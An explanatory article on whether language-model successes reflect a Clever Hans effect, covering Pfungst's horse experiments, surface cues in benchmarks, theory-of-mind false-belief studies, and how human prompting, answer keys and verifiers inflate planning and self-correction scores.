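# Is large language model ability a Clever Hans effect? Surface cues, human prompting and data contamination

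## What Clever Hans did and what the comparison says about language models

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that appeared, in the early 1900s, to do arithmetic, read German and tell the time. In 1904 psychologists found that he was responding to tiny movements that his questioners, who knew the answers, made unknowingly. A Clever Hans effect now means that a subject gets right answers by picking up unintended help instead of by using the ability being tested. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some critics argue that much of what looks like reasoning in these models is a Clever Hans effect.

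### The horse and his questioners

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Around noon each day, visitors could watch him for free in a courtyard in the north of the city. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. When someone asked him for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made simple fraud hard to believe.

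In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to decide whether anyone was signalling to the horse on purpose. Each man watched a different part of von Osten's body, such as the eyes or the right hand, and none saw a signal. Their report ruled out deliberate tricks and any kind of unintentional sign then known. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, although the commission had not said so and had asked for a proper investigation.

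That work fell largely to Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst, whose book *Clever Hans* (1911) records the trials. Pfungst gave the horse problems under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present knew it. He alternated the two so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or sulking horse. Von Osten attributed the failures to Hans losing respect for a questioner who didn't know the answer. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each problem with both men knowing the answer.

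| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a placard | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans was therefore getting information from the people around him. To find out which sense he was using, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he certainly could not.

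Pfungst found that Hans was responding to the questioner's involuntary movements. After asking for a number, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch Hans's foot, which prompted Hans to start tapping. He stopped when the questioner's head came up. This happened at the right moment because the questioner was also counting, growing tenser until the expected number arrived and then relaxing. Pfungst later played the horse himself in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on numbers. All but two made the same involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre.

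He also showed that he could make the horse give wrong answers. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until the 14th tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results. They are stronger evidence than the comparison in the table, because the horse followed the cue even when it led to a wrong answer.

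### Three claims about language models

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, discussed Clever Hans in a December 2025 keynote lecture, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*. In an essay based on the lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she urges AI researchers to adopt the controls that psychologists use with animals and infants. She focuses largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A good score may mislead for several reasons, and people who invoke Clever Hans do not always have the same one in mind, so we need to distinguish three claims.

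One possibility is that the test item contains a surface cue, such as a word or a familiar story pattern, that lets a model predict the answer without the tested ability. Researchers can check for this by changing the right answer while keeping the cue, or changing the cue while keeping the answer. Mitchell describes an example from her work with Martha Lewis on letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They rewrote the puzzles to use an alphabet with some letters out of order, or with symbols in place of letters. People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, but the GPT models of the time did substantially worse.

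A different claim is that the model gets help from the person prompting it, which is the closest parallel to Clever Hans. A prompter who knows the answer can hint at it in the wording, or keep asking for another attempt and stop when the right one appears, much as Hans stopped tapping when von Osten's posture changed. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is the best-known proponent of this view. Pfungst's control, a questioner who does not know the answer, applies directly to language models.

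A language model may also answer correctly because of data contamination, the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in its training data. In 1904, two writers similarly attributed Hans's feats to an enormous mechanical memory. Pfungst tested this explanation by having someone tell Hans a number or a day, which the questioner then asked him to recall. Hans got 2 of 10 right. To control for contamination, researchers can test a language model on items that did not exist when its developers gathered the training data. The items have to be new in substance as well as in wording, since a model may be able to piece together an answer from similar questions in that data.

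These claims are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others. An automatically scored benchmark has no prompter to give hints during the test, but its items may still contain cues or have been in the training data. Freshly written items rule out memorised answers, but they can contain the old cues if their writers follow the old format. The controls do overlap a little, however. A model that fails on an altered item may have been relying on a cue or may have memorised the original, and we cannot tell which from the failure alone.

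The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, shows how this works in practice. Chollet published 800 of his 1,000 puzzles and held back the rest. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model then scored 87.5% on a further set of 100 puzzles that he had designed for testing commercial models and had not released openly. That counts against memorised answers. It does not settle how the model found the solutions. Mitchell and her group gave o3 and two other models simpler puzzles of the same type, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. Where the grid was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people. The remaining rules were either wrong or fitted the examples by way of some pattern that the puzzle's author had not meant. (A stated rule may not be the one that produced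 the grid, so this is suggestive evidence only.)

How far the score falls under a control also matters. Hans dropped from 29 right answers to 3, few enough to be luck. When a model drops from 90% to 70%, help accounts for some of its score but not most of it.

### How much the wording of a test gives away

In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) measured how common surface cues are. They tried to predict the right answers in nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks, including tests of causal, moral, legal and spatial reasoning, from very simple properties of the text. These were mostly counts of single words and of pairs of neighbouring words, but also included measures of readability and variety in vocabulary. For each benchmark, they fitted a logistic regression on one part of the items and tested it on another. A logistic regression is a statistical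 formula that, here, weighs these properties to pick the most likely answer. It cannot reason about law or causes, so if it beats chance, the wording of the items contains cues to the right answers.

They scored the formula with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of answers predicted correctly and P_e is the share expected from guessing. A kappa of zero means the predictions are no better than chance. On a two-choice test where guessing gets 50%, a formula that gets 80% right has a kappa of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Kappa exceeded 0.2, the usual threshold for a small but detectable agreement, in nine of the nineteen benchmarks. Most of the nine showed fair to moderate agreement, and two, on corporate lobbying and spatial inference, exceeded 0.6.

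It is harder to establish whether language models use these cues than to show that the cues exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the answers of 44 models from eleven developers and split the test items into those that the formula had predicted correctly and those that it had not. A model that relies on the same word patterns should do better on the correctly predicted items. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did slightly better on them, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values for these four developers were between 0.059 and 0.090, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The evidence was weaker still for Anthropic and Aleph Alpha, and there was little or none for the other five, though several developers had only two models in the sample.

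The researchers call this inconclusive. The predictable items may simply be easier, in which case a model with the real ability would also do better on them. They doubt this explanation because only some developers' models show the pattern, but they did not alter the items to test it. This is like seeing the questioner's head move at the right moment without testing Hans while the head was kept still. The models' scores were also spread in much the same way on benchmarks with strong cues and on benchmarks with weak ones, which fits poorly with heavy reliance on word patterns.

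*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark that pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. Six features of the answers, concerning negation, hedging, length and vocabulary, identified the true one 68.9% of the time without using the question, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this accuracy came from negation, understandably, because the true reply to a misconception is often a denial. In HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and made-up answers, length was a simpler cue, as the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

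Like Pfungst, Namjoo and colleagues then made the cues point to the wrong answer. They prepared 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of true ones. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using a different existing model's numerical representations of text, and had them pick the true answer in each new pair. Five did worse than chance, although they scored between 61% and 68% on new pairs without the reversal. After retraining on a version of the benchmark without the most lopsided pairs, four of those five improved clearly on the reversed pairs. Training on a benchmark with cues can therefore teach a system the cues. But the experiment used classifiers trained for the purpose, so it doesn't show what a chatbot does when it answers such questions without that training.

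Experimenters can test models that take both pictures and text by removing the picture. *Chimera* (2025) describes such a test, in which any success above the baseline had to come from the wording of the question and the answer options. It reports an effect of about 15% in openly available models, with larger models somewhat less prone to it.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief tasks

The best-known dispute over surface cues in language models concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. In a false-belief task, the test-taker must predict what a character who believes something untrue will think or do. This is a better test than one involving a true belief, because a test-taker can answer correctly about a true belief by reporting the facts, without considering the character. Developmental psychologists devised the two standard versions of the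 false-belief task for young children.

In the mislabelled-container task, a closed tin is labelled "biscuits" but holds buttons. Priya has never seen the tin before and reads the label. The test-taker must say what Priya thinks is inside. The right answer is biscuits, although the test-taker knows about the buttons.

In the moved-object task, Tom puts his keys in a drawer and goes out. While he is away, Ana moves them to a coat pocket. Where will Tom look for them when he comes back? He will look in the drawer, because he did not see Ana move them.

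Stories of both types follow a set pattern: one includes a misleading label, and in the other someone leaves and returns. A test-taker who knows the pattern could give the expected answer without working out anyone's beliefs. Critics raised this possibility when Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that language models could pass such tasks.

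## Kosinski's theory-of-mind claim and the reply that models follow surface cues

Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023) first appeared as a preprint in February 2023 under a bolder title, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The best-performing model in the preprint was davinci-003, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, which did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief tasks.

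In one of the stories, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and cannot see inside it, reads the label. Kosinski gave the model unfinished sentences about the story and recorded how likely it was to continue them with each word. The probability of "popcorn" was 100% for a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside, and the probability of "chocolate" was 99% for a sentence about what she believes is in the bag.

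Kosinski argued from such results that if the standard tests of theory of mind are valid, the models that pass them have it. He trusted the tests, but said that psychologists who deny that the models have theory of mind must conclude that the tests do not measure it and rethink what they have been testing in children.

He also explained how a program that only learns to continue text might acquire such an ability. Text is full of people who want, believe and misunderstand different things, and a model that keeps track of these differences will predict the next word better. In people, too, theory of mind goes along with language ability, and those who grow up with very little language acquire it late. This makes the claim plausible, but the same text supports the rival explanation almost as well, because it contains many stories about mislabelled boxes and moved objects, and a model could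 simply learn how they usually end.

### Ullman's eight alterations

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, tested the rival explanation in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took two of Kosinski's stories and wrote four altered versions of each, in which the original answer was no longer right. In one version of the popcorn story, the bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam can see the popcorn, so the label should not mislead her, but davinci-003 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

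In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and then John comes back. The table gives the probability of the old answer ("chocolate" or the cat's original place) after each change.

| Story | Change | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
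| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Like Pfungst's best trials, these tests keep the cue and change the right answer. But the result for the transparent bag depends on how the question is worded. When Ullman had the model complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, "popcorn" led "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. The question about Mark is also somewhat flawed, because the altered story says that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away, which is odd given that Mark moved the cat.

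One failure can outweigh many successes if the successes fit two explanations and the failure fits only one, so eight failures may matter despite Kosinski's many successes. Ullman compares this to a machine that is said to have learned to multiply. It answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be about 99%, but the failure suggests that it has memorised a table, since a general method would also work on larger numbers. However, many people who can multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, and Ullman did not check how well people do on his altered stories.

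He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma. He thought later models might well pass his altered tasks, but argued that one could still doubt they had theory of mind without giving up the tests for people. When we judge other minds, we consider how the behaviour comes about as well as the behaviour itself. We can ignore a recorded message that wishes us a nice day, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said it. Similarly, we may learn a lot about a child from a false-belief task but much less about a model, which has processed far more language than the child has heard.

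### A larger set of altered stories

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested 15 models on six tasks, and no model did well on all of them. One model got 96% on questions about the social behaviour of animated triangles and a circle. But on stories about tactless remarks, the best model did worse than a rule that always picks the most common answer.

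They then applied Ullman's alterations across Kosinski's stories to produce a new adversarial set, one designed to expose shortcuts. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers instead of in them. Guessing between the two containers would have scored about 50%, so a score of zero means that the model kept giving the answer to the familiar story, much as Hans tapped 20 when Pfungst stayed bent over for too long.

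An older model, davinci-002, had scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on". OpenAI's models had got better at the standard story and worse at these variants, as would be expected if they had learned the standard plot more firmly. But GPT-4 got 83.3% when somebody told the character about the move. The set contained only 73 moved-object examples across all its categories, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

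Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the errors. People seldom write down what is obvious, so models learn from text in which surprising events are more common than in life. Developers also train chat models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that nobody can read. The researchers thought that scores might rise with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. They warned, however, that such prompts can also give the model hints.

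### Kosinski's controls and his replies

Kosinski had meanwhile revised his test at reviewers' request, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the result as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). The revised test has 40 tasks, half with mislabelled containers and half with moved objects. Each task contains a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four in which the two objects or places trade roles. The controls change the false-belief story slightly so that the character believes the truth. Each of the eight stories comes with one question about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model must answer all 16 correctly to solve the task.

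The controls guard against a simple strategy, which is to assume that the character is always wrong. On false-belief stories alone, this strategy scores 100%. In the popcorn task it does much worse:

| Version of the story | Sam's actual belief | Answer if Sam is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The label says "chocolate" and Sam does not look inside | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Sam looks inside before reading the label | Popcorn | Chocolate |
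| The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| A cousin tells Sam to ignore the label, and she believes him | Popcorn | Chocolate |

The reversed versions repeat the pattern, so the strategy gets both false-belief stories right and all six controls wrong. Even if the model answers every question about the facts correctly, it gets only 10 of 16 answers right and fails the task. A model that answers the factual questions correctly but guesses at random between two options for each of the eight beliefs would solve about one task in 256.

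Davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks with the original stories, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories to remove unintended hints, and 20% after he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. Kosinski's own figures support much of the criticism of davinci-003, the model on which he had based his first claim, but they are much harder to reconcile with the view that GPT-4 merely answered as if characters are wrong.

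Kosinski also fed GPT-4 the stories one sentence at a time. Its answer about Sam's belief began as popcorn, shifted towards chocolate when the story mentioned the false label, and settled on chocolate once the story said she did not look inside. He concedes that recall and language patterns probably account for some of the right answers, but argues that neither is likely to produce the right combination of answers across eight nearly identical stories.

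Kosinski has three replies to Ullman. The first is that a few examples do not give a failure rate, since Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks. That is fair, but the study by Shapira and colleagues, which Kosinski also cites, does give rates. The second is that no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent, just as no number of white swans proves that there are no black ones. This is true, but Ullman makes a weaker claim, that the successes are poor evidence of theory of mind if the model gives the same answers when they are wrong. The third is that a test-taker may fail for an unrelated reason. Poor children once missed an item on an intelligence test because they did not know what a regatta was, and davinci-003 may not have understood what "transparent" implies. This is the most serious of the three replies, and researchers have tested it.

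*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter to the same journal, argues that Kosinski did not rule out enough alternative explanations. Pang and colleagues suspect that newer models improved suddenly because they were explicitly trained on theory-of-mind tasks. A model trained this way should see false beliefs wherever a story resembles the standard ones, even when the container is transparent. GPT-4's scores of zero fit this prediction, although a model could also have picked up the habit from ordinary text. Pang and colleagues propose using tests that differ from the published ones in overall pattern as well as in detail. They also propose training older models on theory-of-mind tasks without changing the models' design. If scores then rose sharply, patterns in the data would be enough to explain success. They conclude that it is too early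 to say that models have theory of mind, but they do not claim that models cannot have it.

### Do the altered stories test something else?

GPT-4 usually passed Kosinski's controls, in which the story says outright that Sam looked inside or that someone told her the truth. It failed when it had to infer from the transparent container that she could see the contents. The dispute is partly about whether it failed because it lacks theory of mind or because of an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.

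Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which the models go wrong. They took 14 of the transparent-container stories from Shapira and colleagues and added one piece of information at a time. If GPT-4 failed because it lacked that information, adding it should raise the score. They ran each version of each story 20 times.

| Addition to the story | GPT-4 correct |
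|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Stating that anyone can see inside made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that the word "transparent" was the obstacle. GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. The extra sentence also puts more text between the label and the question, but the 27% for recognising the label suggests that this explains only a small part of the improvement.

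Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because their altered stories are no more like the standard ones than the stories it had failed. But they also regard the missing inference as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, more generously attribute the errors to limited knowledge of the physical world, arguing that a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. The table does not support this very well, since stating the physical fact alone did not help. Knowing that people learn from what they see is much of what a false-belief task is supposed to test, and a story that says the character recognises the contents leaves the reader little to work out.

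People find these stories harder than Ullman assumed. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly on them, although both people and models had been near perfect on the standard task. This undermines Shapira and colleagues' rule that a model lacks theory of mind in general if it fails a single task, because many people would then lack it too. However, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that the models did significantly worse than people.

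In that later paper, Ullman and his co-authors accept that alterations like his can add auxiliary demands. A written story also differs from the puppet show a child would watch, because readers expect a writer to mention only what matters. A sentence about a label therefore invites them to use it. One of the adversarial stories calls the label confusing, which hints that somebody is about to be confused. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the extra demands of each test, add controls for them, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

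### Matching people's answers or their computation

Even researchers who agreed on the scores could still disagree about what it means to have theory of mind. Hu and colleagues describe the ability as a mapping from an action A to the mental state M behind it. A person gets from A to M by some computation f, while a model gets from A to M′ by a computation f′. Whether the model gives the same answers as people (M′ = M) is a separate question from whether it reaches them in the same way (f′ = f). A model that looked up every answer in a table could meet the first condition but not the second.

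Hu and colleagues believe this explains much of the dispute. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly point to answers that match those of humans, and those who deny it mostly use altered items to argue that the computation differs from that of humans. Hu and colleagues care about the computation. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its head. Nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for animals.

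Kosinski leans towards judging understanding by behaviour. He cites Alan Turing's remark that we politely assume other people think without demanding proof. To answer the objection that a machine only follows instructions, he imagines replacing each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room, where a clerk follows rules that reproduce what the neuron did. No clerk would understand Chinese, but Kosinski holds that the whole system would, just as the brain did. This shows that simple parts do not rule out understanding, but not that a language model is arranged in the right way to have it.

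In the 2023 results, GPT-4's answers about transparent containers did not match people's answers very well, so they count against the model under either definition. The choice of definition matters much more when a model passes.

### Newer models and what happens inside them

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. Their sample included GPT-5, Claude and Grok-4. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles, in case the models had trained on the published ones. The reasoning models handled altered stories and changes of wording more consistently than other models, though De Haan and colleagues warn that they could not fully control the comparisons. They attribute the result to a more reliable search for the right answer rather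 than a new kind of social reasoning. The failures of 2023 are therefore no longer a good guide to what the leading models do, although the new stories were not entirely new, because they were built on published principles.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) replaced the familiar plots with a task in which people and models had to persuade a simulated partner to choose one of three proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. When OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, was told what the partner knew and wanted, it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 22% for people. When the persuader had to find this out by asking, people succeeded 29% of the time and o1-preview did not clearly beat a 10% chance level. The models asked about the partner's knowledge and wishes less often than people did. A model may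 be good at using information about someone's mind but poor at recognising the need to ask for it.

GPT-5 did better in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which used two repeated games against computer opponents. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5's earnings in this game did not differ significantly from people's. In the other, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents that reasoned to different depths and outperformed people. Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of strategy to the players' choices, and found signs that language models were anticipating what their opponents expected. Familiar story patterns cannot explain this, but it is only indirect evidence of how the language models compute their choices, since different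 internal processes can produce the same sequence of choices.

Researchers can examine the computation more directly by intervening on a model's internal states and seeing how its answers change. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with simple stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other knowing. They found that the model links each character, object and state with internal tags. When asked what a character believes, the model uses the tags to look back and retrieve the matching state. If the story includes a statement that one character can see the other, the model uses a further lookback to retrieve what the other did and update the observer's belief.

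The lookback study, co-written by Natalie Shapira, who led the Clever Hans study, is evidence against the idea that models only react to words such as "label". *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) adds that a model holds the possible answer in one place and chooses between a character's belief and reality in another. It does not claim that such internal states meet philosophers' criteria for beliefs. The stories in the lookback study state who can see whom, whereas with a transparent bag the model has to infer that a character can see what is inside.

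## Kambhampati's view that the human prompter supplies the answer

In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati discussed cases in which a person prompts a language model over several turns until it produces a correct plan. He argued that the model only generates guesses, while the person, who can tell a correct plan from an incorrect one, steers it towards the answer, often without meaning to. He therefore credited the person with any accuracy, and doubted that the method would help someone who didn't know the answer.

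Kambhampati works on automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. He thinks that language models instead do what he calls approximate retrieval. They piece together text resembling their training data, and the result may or may not be a plan that works. For any claim that prompting improved a model's plan, he asks whether a person or a program does the prompting, who certifies that the final answer is correct, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or are only instructions to try again.

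### What models could plan alone

Kambhampati's group first measured what models could do without human guidance. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 600 problems from Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise. In each problem, the model had to plan how to stack three to five coloured blocks in a given order, moving one block at a time and only if nothing was on top of it. A program called VAL checked the plans. The researchers also disguised the problems by renaming the actions and conditions, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", or by replacing names with random strings. The table shows how many of the 600 problems GPT-4 solved.

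| Names | No example | One solved example | One example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 210 | 206 | 214 |
| Misleading words | 1 | 26 | 54 |
| Random strings | 0 | 12 | Not tested |

Conventional planning programs solve the disguised problems as easily as the originals, because they use only the rules. GPT-4 had the same rules in its prompt, so the sharp drop in its performance on the disguised problems suggests it relied on what the words usually mean. Of 50 people who each tried one problem with ordinary names, 39 found a valid plan. Nobody tested people on the disguised version, which would probably be harder for them too.

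This experiment gives Kambhampati's argument a baseline by showing how a model performs alone, though it does not test the effect of a human prompter. If a model fails alone and succeeds in conversation, something in the conversation must have helped.

### Hints in worked examples

A person can help the model by writing worked examples into the prompt, as in many forms of chain-of-thought prompting. The examples show the model which facts matter and in what order to use them. Shapira and colleagues warned about hints because they can reveal the structure of the task in the same way. For instance, an example that lists what each character can see would point the model to the step that GPT-4 missed with transparent containers.

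In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) measured how specific such help has to be. They used 261 very easy problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of them without help and 5.0% when the prompt added "let's think step by step". With worked examples of exactly this kind of problem, it solved 59.3%.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that worked examples help only when they closely match the problem. GPT-4 did slightly better in their tests than this suggests. Examples of a general method, which takes any arrangement apart and rebuilds it, raised its score on the easy problems to 51.3%. But they did not meaningfully improve its score on the full range of Blocksworld problems, which the method was meant to solve. Even the narrow examples, which showed stacks of two and three blocks, helped much less as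 the stacks grew taller, whereas a person who understood how to stack three blocks would have little trouble with ten.

These examples did not contain the answers to the test problems, so GPT-4 still had to do more than Hans, who needed a signal for every question. The prompter supplied a method, which the model could apply only to similar problems.

### Stopping when the answer is right

Back-prompting, which means telling a model that its answer is wrong and asking it to try again, gives the model help more like the kind Clever Hans received. In his 2023 column, Kambhampati used "chain of thought" loosely to mean human prompting in general. His revised version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), directs the Clever Hans charge at repeated prompting.

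The prompter need not give any hint about the content of the answer. Suppose that someone guesses at random on questions with four options. The guesser gets 25% right in one try. Now let someone with the answer key ask for another guess whenever the answer is wrong, and stop when it is right. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of success within k tries is

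1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.25 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The guesser has learned nothing, and the gain of 51 percentage points over a single guess comes from the person who knew when to stop. A guesser who never repeated an option would reach 100% in four tries. The cue helps much less when right answers are rare. With p = 0.01, five tries succeed only about 5% of the time.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this cue on language models in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Earlier studies had reported that models improved when asked to review and correct their own answers. Huang and colleagues noticed that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop. They repeated the procedure with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of correction. Without the key, only the model's own review determined whether its answer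 changed.

| Model and test | First answer | Corrected, with the key | Corrected, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

This study comes closest of those here to Pfungst's comparison of questioners who knew the answer with questioners who did not. When the answer key was removed, the gain disappeared in every row. The common-sense questions have five options, so two random guesses among the remaining four would have fixed half of GPT-3.5's errors and raised its score to about 88%. With the key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, only slightly more than those guesses would have achieved.

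The drops in the last column may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Asking a model to look for problems may itself push it to abandon a good answer, as GPT-3.5 often did on the common-sense questions. With three other wordings, GPT-4-Turbo ended no more than three points below its first score. It is safer to conclude that the models of 2023 gained nothing from reviewing their answers than that reviewing made them worse.

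Huang and colleagues also found a case in which the request for feedback described the task more fully than the original prompt had. In that earlier study of a constrained writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 44% to 67%. When they put the fuller description in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

### Answer keys and verifiers

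In these experiments, oracle feedback comes from a person or program that already has the correct answer. Kambhampati does not object to feedback from an external verifier such as VAL. VAL follows the proposed plan action by action, checking that the rules allow each one, and then checks that the plan reaches the goal. It does this without being given a correct plan for comparison.

A verifier also signals when the model should stop, so the arithmetic above applies to it too. But a model paired with a verifier can solve a problem that nobody has solved, while an answer key only lets it reach answers that somebody already has. That ability is real, but it belongs to the pair and doesn't show that the model could do the work alone.

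Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built their proposal in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* on this distinction. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Some critics check correctness, and others judge qualities such as style. If a critic objects, a controller turns the objections into a new prompt, which may be just "try again" or a list of every fault. The loop ends when all the critics responsible for correctness accept the plan. People help to describe the domain and clarify the problem beforehand, but the design keeps them out of the loop, partly to save their time and partly to avoid the Clever Hans effect.

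Any plan the loop outputs is correct if the critics' description of the domain is correct. The system may still fail to find a plan, because the model has to propose a good one before the critics can accept it. Someone also has to write the critics, which is easy for arithmetic puzzles but hard for many practical problems.

Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried such a loop. They took 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and gave it VAL's error reports for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of them. It solved only 5 of 50 disguised problems that it had failed, as would be expected if it rarely produced a good guess to select.

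The 82% success rate does not by itself show that GPT-4 understood the feedback. A model with an 11% chance of success on each round, regardless of VAL's feedback, would do about as well. However, that model would average roughly six rounds when it succeeded, while GPT-4 averaged 3.7. The feedback may have helped, or some problems may have been easier than others.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue against relying on the model as its own verifier, based on tests on graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it critiqued its own work, it did worse than with a single attempt, because it rejected correct colourings and went on to wrong ones. However, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) presents self-critique as a way to improve plans, including plans for disguised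 Blocksworld problems.

### Reasoning models without a prompter

One can object that models no longer need the help Kambhampati described. Reasoning models can work without worked examples or a person's replies between attempts, and when a program scores a single final answer, nobody can signal to the model when to stop.

*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that o1-preview, given no examples, solved 587 of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 317 of the disguised ones. DeepSeek's R1, an openly available reasoning model, solved 582 ordinary problems and 256 disguised ones. GPT-4 had solved 210 and 1.

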